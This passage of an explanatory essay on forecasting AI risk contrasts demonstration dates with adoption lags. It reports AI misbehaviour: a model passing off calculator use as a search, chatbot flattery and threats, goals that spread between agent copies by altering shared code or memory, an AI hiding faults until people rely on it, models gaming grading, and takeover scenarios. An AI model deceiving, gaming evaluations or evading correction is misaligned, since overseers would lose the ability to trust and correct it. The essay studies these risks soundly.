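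The least accurate prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

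Calculator hacking is a mild alignment failure that first appeared with GPT-5.1. It was common enough that, at GPT-5.4's rate, 10,000 ordinary replies would contain three or four cases. Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release. A modest test of ordinary conversations could therefore have found this failure without mass use.

Replayed conversations also look more like real use to the model. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. But OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Each replay tests only one reply, so it can't show how weeks of conversation affect a person.

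### Bing's threats and GPT-4o's flattery

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited public preview on 7 February 2023. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited sessions to five questions. At least one user of an earlier trial in India had already complained about rude replies in November 2022.

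OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, despite having more evidence beforehand. It updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated test results generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update.

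The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for up to five days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement.

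The flattery was common enough for testers to notice, so the rare-failure formula doesn't explain this case. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same misleading result, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial that users could opt into to give direct feedback.

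### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The rates in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people come from The Decoder, which assumed about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
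|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures count people who may be in distress or too attached to ChatGPT, whether or not it harmed them. The groups overlap. Small detection errors can also greatly distort the estimates when a condition is rare. If the true share were 0.07% and the detector also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, the estimate would be about double the true share.

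The rates help explain why a small trial could miss these users. In a given week, a random sample of 1,000 users would include 1.5 people with signs of suicidal planning on average, and would have a 22% chance of including none. For the trial to reveal a failure, the model would also have to fail one of those few people while somebody was checking.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish how many remained in ordinary use. If ChatGPT failed 1% of the people with signs of suicidal planning, it would fail 12,000 people a week. Deciding what counts as a failure is also hard. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI has since worked on conversations where signs of danger emerge gradually across many ordinary-looking messages.

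Character.AI, founded in 2021, offers chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters that users invent. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or violence, or had sent their children sexual content. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the suits.

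Character.AI added pop-up messages about mental-health help and, in late 2025, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, about three years after it had opened to the public. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes this history and notes that the company was also competing with much larger ones. Character.AI, which investors had once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, which will keep running.

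### Alignment failures, product decisions and disputed cases

| Case | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's insults and threats | Alignment failure | Microsoft did not intend them, and users had not generally asked for them |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Alignment failure | Training rewarded a habit that OpenAI did not want |
| Calculator hacking | Alignment failure | The model presented a calculation as a search |
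| Open-ended companion chats for under-18s | Product decision | Character.AI chose to offer them and later chose to stop |
| Chatbots posing as therapists | Mainly a product decision | Character.AI allowed chatbots to play such roles |
| Deaths and psychological harm alleged in lawsuits | Disputed | The parties disagree about what caused the harm |

Some cases fit more than one category. OpenAI made a product decision when it released the update despite its testers' doubts, but the flattery was an alignment failure. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Bryan Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that everything the user shared would stay private. The company allowed the role, but it may not have intended the false promise.

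Settlements don't establish cause, because a company may settle without accepting that its product caused a death. Someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and it may then help, make things worse or have little effect. More evidence may come from California, where, according to OpenAI, a court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

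### How scale creates failures

The formula treats p as fixed, but mass use can also change p, partly by bringing in new kinds of users. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations with people in crisis and never fails otherwise. If such conversations grow from 0.01% of the total to 1%, the overall failure rate rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000. If the total number of conversations also grows tenfold, there will be 1,000 times as many failures, even though the model hasn't changed.

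Users' reactions can also change the model. The GPT-4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. More ratings would not have solved the problem, because they would only have measured more precisely what people liked at the time, which can differ from what is good for them.

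Finally, copies of the same model can fail together. If a million agents each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, about one will fail each day, and the developer can learn from these small failures. If a shared trigger, such as a particular web page, instead makes 1,000 of them fail at once every 1,000 days, the average is the same, but the developer may see no failures for nearly three years and then 1,000 in a day. Copies can also influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

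### Motives that change during use

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model can start out with mostly good motives and acquire dangerous ones while people are using it. An unusual situation, such as a very ambitious real-world task, might lead one copy to adopt a harmful long-term goal. That copy would have a reason to spread the goal to other copies, so that more of them would work towards it. It could leave messages in shared code, alter other copies' memory files or instructions, or tamper with the servers that run them. Some of this could also happen by accident, since models tend to continue patterns in the text they read.

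The chance that a harmful goal appears somewhere follows the rare-failure formula, but what happens next depends on how readily the goal spreads. The problem will usually die out if each affected copy passes the goal to fewer than one other on average, but above that rate it can grow until somebody stops it. Testing copies one at a time can't measure this rate.

Redwood considers this the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. It still thinks this is quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they do. Its main precedent is xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a period in July 2025. This shows that an odd trait can spread through public posts, but it is weak evidence about long-term goals. xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that made it more likely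 to echo users' posts, and there is no sign that Grok tried to recruit other copies.

This problem could also arise without public release, inside a company that runs thousands of agents with shared code and memory, so the relevant exposure is the total amount of connected use, internal or public. Redwood found that only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed the danger explicitly, and that even that report didn't carry the discussion through to its overall assessment.

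### Gradual loss of control

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems are easiest to train on goals that people can measure, which can differ from what people want. A police force that wants less crime might train a system to reduce reported crime, which the system could do by discouraging reports. As companies and governments hand over more decisions, such systems would increasingly push society toward the measured goals. People would find the systems harder to correct because they would depend on them to understand what was happening, and because anyone who stopped using them would fall behind competitors.

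Christiano's essay also describes a more sudden catastrophe. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because doing so gains them more. Once society depended on them, a war, cyberattack or natural disaster could start a chain of failures from which people could not recover.

The rare-failure formula helps little with the gradual version, because no single conversation has to go wrong. The danger depends on how deeply firms use AI, so it could remain small even if half of them used it, as long as they used it lightly. GPT-4o's flattery is a small example of the same mechanism. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings, which taught it to please users in ways that somewhat harmed their interests. OpenAI noticed within days and could restore the old version in about 24 hours, whereas Christiano worries about a world in which nobody could do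 either.

### A fault that stays hidden until people rely on AI

Dating alignment failures by when they appear can be misleading. If an AI behaved well until people widely relied on it, the failure would first appear in mass use, even though the fault arose earlier, perhaps during training. For such an AI, p would be close to zero until that point and then rise sharply. The rule of three would be useless, because it assumes that the chance of failure is the same in the test as it is later.

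Hiding a fault for that long would be difficult. Redwood points out that the AI would have to avoid detection in most tests and keep its aims through training. For this reason, Redwood expects motives that spread during use to become dangerous at a lower level of ability. Replayed conversations make hiding harder because they lack many of the signs of a test. But an AI could wait for something that no replay contains, such as real control of a company's servers.

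None of the failures in the table has to be explained by an AI hiding a fault. Testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o before its release, and calculator hacking would have appeared in a replay. But if an AI were successfully hiding a fault, no one would have seen it fail yet, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the objection.

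## How published forecasts treat the two dates

The best-known forecasts about AI give dates for different events. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of all mental work to being able to do all of it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), predicts how quickly AI will change the economy. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published the same month, follows one company as it automates its own AI research.

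| Forecast | What it dates | Lag before use | When the danger arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey | When machines could do all tasks (2047) or all occupations (2116) more cheaply than people | Not estimated | Not specified |
| Davidson's model | The time from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them (about 3 years) | Up to a year per task, if employers make it a priority | As abilities grow, especially in AI research |
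| *AI as Normal Technology* | When AI transforms the economy (over decades) | Decades | Mainly when people use AI |
| *AI 2027* | When AI automates AI research inside a company (2027) | Almost none inside AI companies | During internal use |

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey of researchers. In autumn 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

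Another question concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 aren't meant to represent the time firms would need to adopt the machines. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job, they can presumably do the job, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and don't know what causes it.

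At least part of the gap may come from how the questions were framed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have answered the occupations question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction not to. The gap was more than 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample, but that doesn't show which answer is better.

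A second framing effect in the survey came from how it asked about timing. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a much less precise summary, which pools tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

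For both 2047 and 2116, the machines must also cost less than human workers, so neither is strictly a demonstration date. A first demonstration that cost ten times a worker's wage would not count. The survey used a looser standard for 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so a task could be feasible before anyone had demonstrated it.

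The survey's best-known results on danger include neither date. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone giving that answer might fear either a single system in a laboratory or a society that had handed most of its decisions to AI.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that Grace ran the survey again in 2024. More than 1,000 researchers took part that December, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026). The 2047 and 2116 dates are therefore three years old and come from the previous survey.

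### Davidson's gap between "could" and "does"

Davidson's report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily perform all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

Here, AI can "readily" do a task if an organisation would profit from giving it the task and could finish the necessary engineering and changes to its procedures within a year if it made this a priority. This is a stricter test than a laboratory demonstration, but it doesn't require anyone to have made the switch. Many organisations have other priorities, so AI might readily be able to do 20% of tasks while actually doing far fewer.

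The effect of a delay in adoption depends on whether its length changes. Suppose AI could readily do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. If employers always took three years to switch, AI would be doing those shares of tasks in 2033 and 2036, so the change would still take three years. But if the delay fell from three years to one because more capable AI was easier to install, the dates would be 2033 and 2034. The economy would then change three times as fast as the technology had, and a forecaster watching only adoption would have very little warning.

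The effect of a delay also depends on where it occurs, because in Davidson's model AI helps to design better chips and software as well as doing ordinary work. If hotels take an extra year to adopt AI, the economy gets the benefits later, but if AI companies take an extra year to use it in their own research, all the more capable systems that follow are delayed too. Davidson considers a fast takeoff dangerous mainly because it leaves people little time to notice and fix problems in one generation of AI before the next arrives.

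### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be as large as those of electricity or the internet, and to take about as long to arrive. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it, adopting the product, and the wider diffusion that may require new ways of working and new laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, Narayanan calls the final stage "adaptation" and gives an AI example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps, and extreme personalisation. An invention therefore has a demonstration date and a product has a release date, while adaptation is closer to depth of use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

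The best example in "AI as Normal Technology" of slow adoption where safety matters is a tool from the medical-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This made the predictions look good on old records, but it didn't help detect sepsis before a doctor suspected it.

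The sepsis tool also shows that demonstration dates can be wrong. It would have been a mistake to record Epic's tests as the date when AI could predict sepsis, because the tests partly showed that the tool could detect a doctor's suspicion, which is subtly different from the task it faced in the hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit another crime. They found that most relied on simple methods that are decades old, and they attribute this mainly to safety, since complicated models are harder to predict in untested circumstances. That is plausible, but an insurer may also keep a simple formula because a newer method would add little. If so, part of the apparent lag exists because switching has little benefit, and it would be a poor guide to how long people take to adopt something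 much better.

For less dangerous work, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that habits and organisations change slowly even when a product is free. It notes that American adults used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, and compares its spread to that of electricity in factories.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, meaning use in the world, so even very fast progress in methods would not bring the risks forward by much. Some evidence supports this view. A September 2025 guide to the essay, on the site of the same name, points out that harms from companion chatbots and flattery surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

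The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because it came from an internal test at OpenAI. They could reasonably count an internal test as a kind of deployment. But then slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not protect against this kind of failure, because it can happen whenever one company decides to run a test.

### AI 2027 and the reply to the slow view

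*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming and then builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, all within 2027. The public can buy a cheaper model by the middle of the year. OpenBrain later builds a model with dangerous aims, and is still the only one using it when researchers find evidence of those aims. The danger in the scenario therefore begins during internal use, before most of the economy has changed.

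*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, first argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it could use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

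These figures undermine the claim that caution always keeps AI out of high-stakes work for decades. They are weaker evidence of how much doctors and lawyers depend on it, since they include occasional users. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent is a poor measure of importance, because an official could get the figures for a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is a fair point about influence, but an economy in which people occasionally consult AI is very different from one that depends on it.

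The two sides also draw different lessons from driverless cars. Narayanan and Kapoor say that development took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of real-world testing. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so AI that learned as efficiently as people would not need decades of feedback. But however fast a car learned to drive, it would still have to travel a very long way to prove that it matches human drivers' safety record, because they have fatal crashes so rarely. Society gives teenagers a licence after a short test, so part of this delay is a choice about how much proof to demand from a machine.

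The most important argument for forecasting is about who has to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project concentrates on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and accepts that factories face more obstacles. AI companies are lightly regulated, have expert staff and already use their newest models. If those models can do AI research, they can help build better ones, which can do more of the research. A company could go through several rounds of this while an insurer was still deciding whether to connect an AI agent to its claims system. The resulting AI could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to relax rules.

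Even if adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in most of the economy, this scenario is no safer unless AI research is also slow to automate. They argue that it will be, because companies already use a lot of AI in their research and its role will probably keep growing gradually. They also think powerful AI needs feedback from the outside world, which better research inside a company can't replace.

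### What the two camps agreed in November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement was published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Much of their agreement depends on what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

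Both camps agreed that before strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, and industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems and build the connections and procedures they need. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all. They expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests within a few years, perhaps by 2027 or 2028, but would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

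They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that tests will miss some failures, that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. The last point is important because it concerns internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will take off inside a company, but they want governments to watch for it.

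The remaining dispute is mostly about how strong AGI could arise. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will build it just by making language models larger in a laboratory. They expect that people will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Each median had moved two to four years later since *AI 2027* appeared that April, partly because of events and partly because the forecasters had improved their model.

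Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively, with each system building a better successor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) still considered their framework correct unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

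The joint statement doesn't give an equally clear test for *AI 2027*. The change in its medians suggests that slower progress would push its dates back without changing its basic view. A better test would be whether progress speeds up much once a company automates nearly all its AI research. If it hardly does, because the company has to wait for experiments, chips or data from the outside world, that would count strongly against the forecast.

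Disagreements among other people may be more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow from it. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff. By 2030, 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff know more about its models, but they also have unusual jobs, and many have money at stake.

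### How the forecasts looked by October 2026

On 24 October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest behind, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The errors varied widely, and sorting them by subject is more informative than the overall result.

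| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Ability: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Ability: solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median researcher, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
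| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic combined, annualised | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue: largest AI company, annualised | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Adoption: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Wider economy: effect on GDP and employment | Nothing large by now (most forecasters) | Nothing large |

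The worst errors were about what AI could do. In late 2024 the median researcher thought AI was about 30 years from solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million reward. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years later. Todd had also not expected a FrontierMath score as high as 97% until 2030, but it came more than three years early.

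Forecasters did better on adoption. The share of work tasks involving AI was 1.4 times what most had predicted, but if that share grows by 50% a year, the error equals only about ten months of growth. This comparison uses only one adoption forecast, so it does not show that adoption is always easier to predict.

Revenue reflects both capability and use. It grows when better models attract new customers and when existing customers use more. A firm that spends $1 million a year on coding agents brings in as much as about 4,200 people paying $20 a month, so revenue can rise very quickly while the number of users rises slowly. Revenue growth is therefore better evidence that some customers are using AI more than that AI use has become routine across the economy.

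*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, and preliminary data in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development predicted to take 24 months would take 37. Their simple extrapolation at that speed puts the transition from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later, before counting any speedup from AI doing the research. They were grading their own work, but Todd also considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

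None of this settles the argument between the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the absence of a large effect on GDP by 2026, but so would Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen before strong AGI. Both camps also predicted fast progress on tests.

One of their shared predictions, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks too cautious. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a special case because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it, so Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that medicine or economics will be slower. But the result is a reason to put less trust in either camp's forecasts of AI ability when they assume that AI lacks original ideas.

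The most useful evidence would come from inside AI companies. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. This counts in favour of the AI Futures Project's view, since slow adoption in other industries has evidently not prevented the speed-up, but it is also compatible with the gradual increase that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A speed-up of five or ten times would be much harder to reconcile with their view.

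### Christiano's three-year warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's account of the lectures, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The warning includes a time frame for a takeover, but no dates for when a capability would be demonstrated or routinely used.

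Over Christiano's three years, AI abilities would probably change far more than working habits. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times, and a horizon of 27 hours would become nearly 14 years of full-time human work. Even if every American employee eventually used AI daily at work, the recent trend would bring the share who do to only 50% by late 2029, around the end of the three years. People would have to depend on AI much more deeply than that before the gradual loss of control described in the 2019 essay became likely.

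A takeover by November 2029 is therefore more plausible if it starts with a few organisations that adopt AI early and give it a lot of power. The most likely is an AI company that uses a model for its own research, though it could also be a government or an army. The fault that Christiano describes would arise in training, before any customer could use the model. A demonstration that a model can outwit its supervisors would not be enough for a takeover, because the model would also need computers, money or control over its successors, which internal use could give it.

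The most important date for this warning is therefore when a company first lets a sufficiently capable model do most of its AI research with little supervision. Christiano could think that date is close and still expect most offices to change slowly. The warning should also include a probability, because one listener may take "high risk" to mean 20% and another 60%.

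## Comparing the cases and writing a forecast with two dates

In every case with enough data to compare, people recognised a serious harm before half of the possible users had adopted the technology. In four of the cases below, they recognised it before a tenth had adopted it.

| Technology and measure | Demonstration | 10% use | 50% use | Deeper use | First recognised serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
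| Electric motors, share of US factory horsepower | 1883 | About 1903 | About 1918 | A motor on every machine, common only after the First World War | 1881, a death from a street-lighting generator |
| Computers, share of US workers | 1951 | 1975–77 (extrapolated) | About 1998 | Several more years of reorganisation in each firm | 1986, the Therac-25 overdoses |
| Internet, share of US households | 1969 | About 1996 | 2001 | 12.6% of large business sites had changed their work by 2000 | 1988, the Morris worm |
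| Industrial robots, share of US firms | 1961 | Not reached | Not reached | Routine for welding in large car plants | 1979, a death at a Ford plant |
| Driverless taxis, share of US miles | 2015 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 2018, a death in an Uber test |
| Generative AI, share of US employees using AI at least a few times a year | 2020 | 2023 at the latest | February 2026 | 16% used AI daily in August 2026 | 2024, a lawsuit over a teenager's death (cause disputed) |
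| AI agents, share of work done unsupervised | March 2025, for hour-long software tasks at 50% success | No survey | No survey | No survey | July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face |

The last column favours accidents, because an electrocution has a date and a slow change in wages doesn't.

The dates for motors are fairly secure. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* puts motors at about 12% of factory horsepower in 1904, 39% in 1914 and 55% in 1919. Interpolating between these intermediate years gives almost the same dates for 10% and 50% as the ten-yearly figures do.

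The robot row depends more on which firms count as possible users. The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* quotes a survey in which 71% of firms said robots were "not applicable" to their business. If the same share applied to the firms in the Census Bureau's survey, excluding those firms would raise robot use from 2% to about 7%. Among manufacturers alone, The Body Problem's figure is 8.3%. Robot use is below the 10% mark on all three measures.

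### What the cases share and where they differ

Shallow use came well before deep use wherever there are data on both. At large American business sites in 2000, for example, basic internet access was about seven times as common as using the internet to change how the site worked. Reorganisation takes longest because each organisation has to do it for itself. A manufacturer can design a better motor and sell it to a thousand factories, but each factory has to work out its own floor plan. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn separately what works in each industry, or even in each firm.

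Counting the workers at firms that have adopted a technology can hide this difference. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023), 52% of manufacturing workers were at firms that used some advanced technology to automate tasks. As with the earlier figures for robots, that share is an upper limit on the share of workers affected.

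The cases differ most in what an adopter has to buy, how much harm a mistake can do and who has to agree. A chatbot needs no new equipment, while motors often needed a whole power plant. The other two factors vary even between uses of AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and doctors' training. A programmer can decide alone to try an assistant, and can run the code to see whether it works. A wrong diagnosis can harm a patient, and a hospital, a regulator and the doctors all have a say in whether to use the system.

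### Choosing a comparison for an AI risk

The redesign of factories around electric motors is the best comparison for the gradual loss of control that Christiano described. That danger requires organisations to depend on AI so heavily that they can't easily stop using it. In American factories, machines with their own motors took 20 to 30 years to become common after they were first used. Dependence on AI could develop faster, because AI needs no new buildings and can write some of the code that connects it to a firm's software. The history of electricity is a reason to doubt that a high rate of chatbot use means deep dependence, but it doesn't show that deep dependence will take at least 20 years.

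The home internet is a better guide to harms that reach people through ordinary conversation with AI, such as flattery or bad advice to someone in crisis, because both the internet and generative AI spread through cheap subscriptions to people who already owned the equipment. But generative AI has already spread faster than the internet did, so current surveys of AI use are more useful for forecasting these harms than any historical lag.

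Driverless cars are the closest comparison for uses where one error can kill, because it takes so much driving to learn how often rare failures happen. The Therac-25 shows that a technology can be dangerous without a large market, since only eleven machines were ever installed. Industrial robots are a good comparison for humanoids and other machines that a buyer has to fit into a particular workplace.

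For an AI system that breaks into computers, the Morris worm is a much better comparison than the curve of household internet adoption. The worm's damage depended on how many computers it could reach and how many of them shared the same flaws, not on how many people had chosen to use it.

None of these cases covers a developer that uses its own AI system to do AI research. General Electric comes closest among the early adopters, since it made electric motors and ran its own factories with them, but it didn't use the motors to design better ones. Engineers do use computers to design new chips, but each new generation of chips needed a factory, and most of the chips' users were outside the company that made them.

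An AI developer can use its own new model without a sales contract, delivery or training course, because its staff built the model and its computers already run it. The lag from a successful test to use in research may therefore be weeks, or even days. Anthropic experimented with waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, which would make little sense if its researchers normally waited longer. Companies rarely publish these dates, so a forecaster has to use a wide range of lags.

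### Adding a lag to a demonstration date

A forecast with two dates can start from a simple sum:

R = D + L

D is the date a capability is demonstrated, R is the date by which a stated share of possible users use it routinely, and L is the time between the two. D and L are both uncertain, so the forecaster lists possible values for each and gives every value a probability.

In an invented example, the task is to keep a company's accounts for a month without supervision, and routine use means use by 10% of firms. The demonstration year, D, is 2027, 2029 or 2033, with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The lag, L, is 2, 8 or 20 years, with the same chances, and does not depend on D. The chance of each combination is therefore the product of two chances. For example, a demonstration in 2027 followed by a lag of 8 years has a chance of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

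| Demonstration date | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years | Lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 (9%) | 2035 (12%) | 2047 (9%) |
| 2029 | 2031 (12%) | 2037 (16%) | 2049 (12%) |
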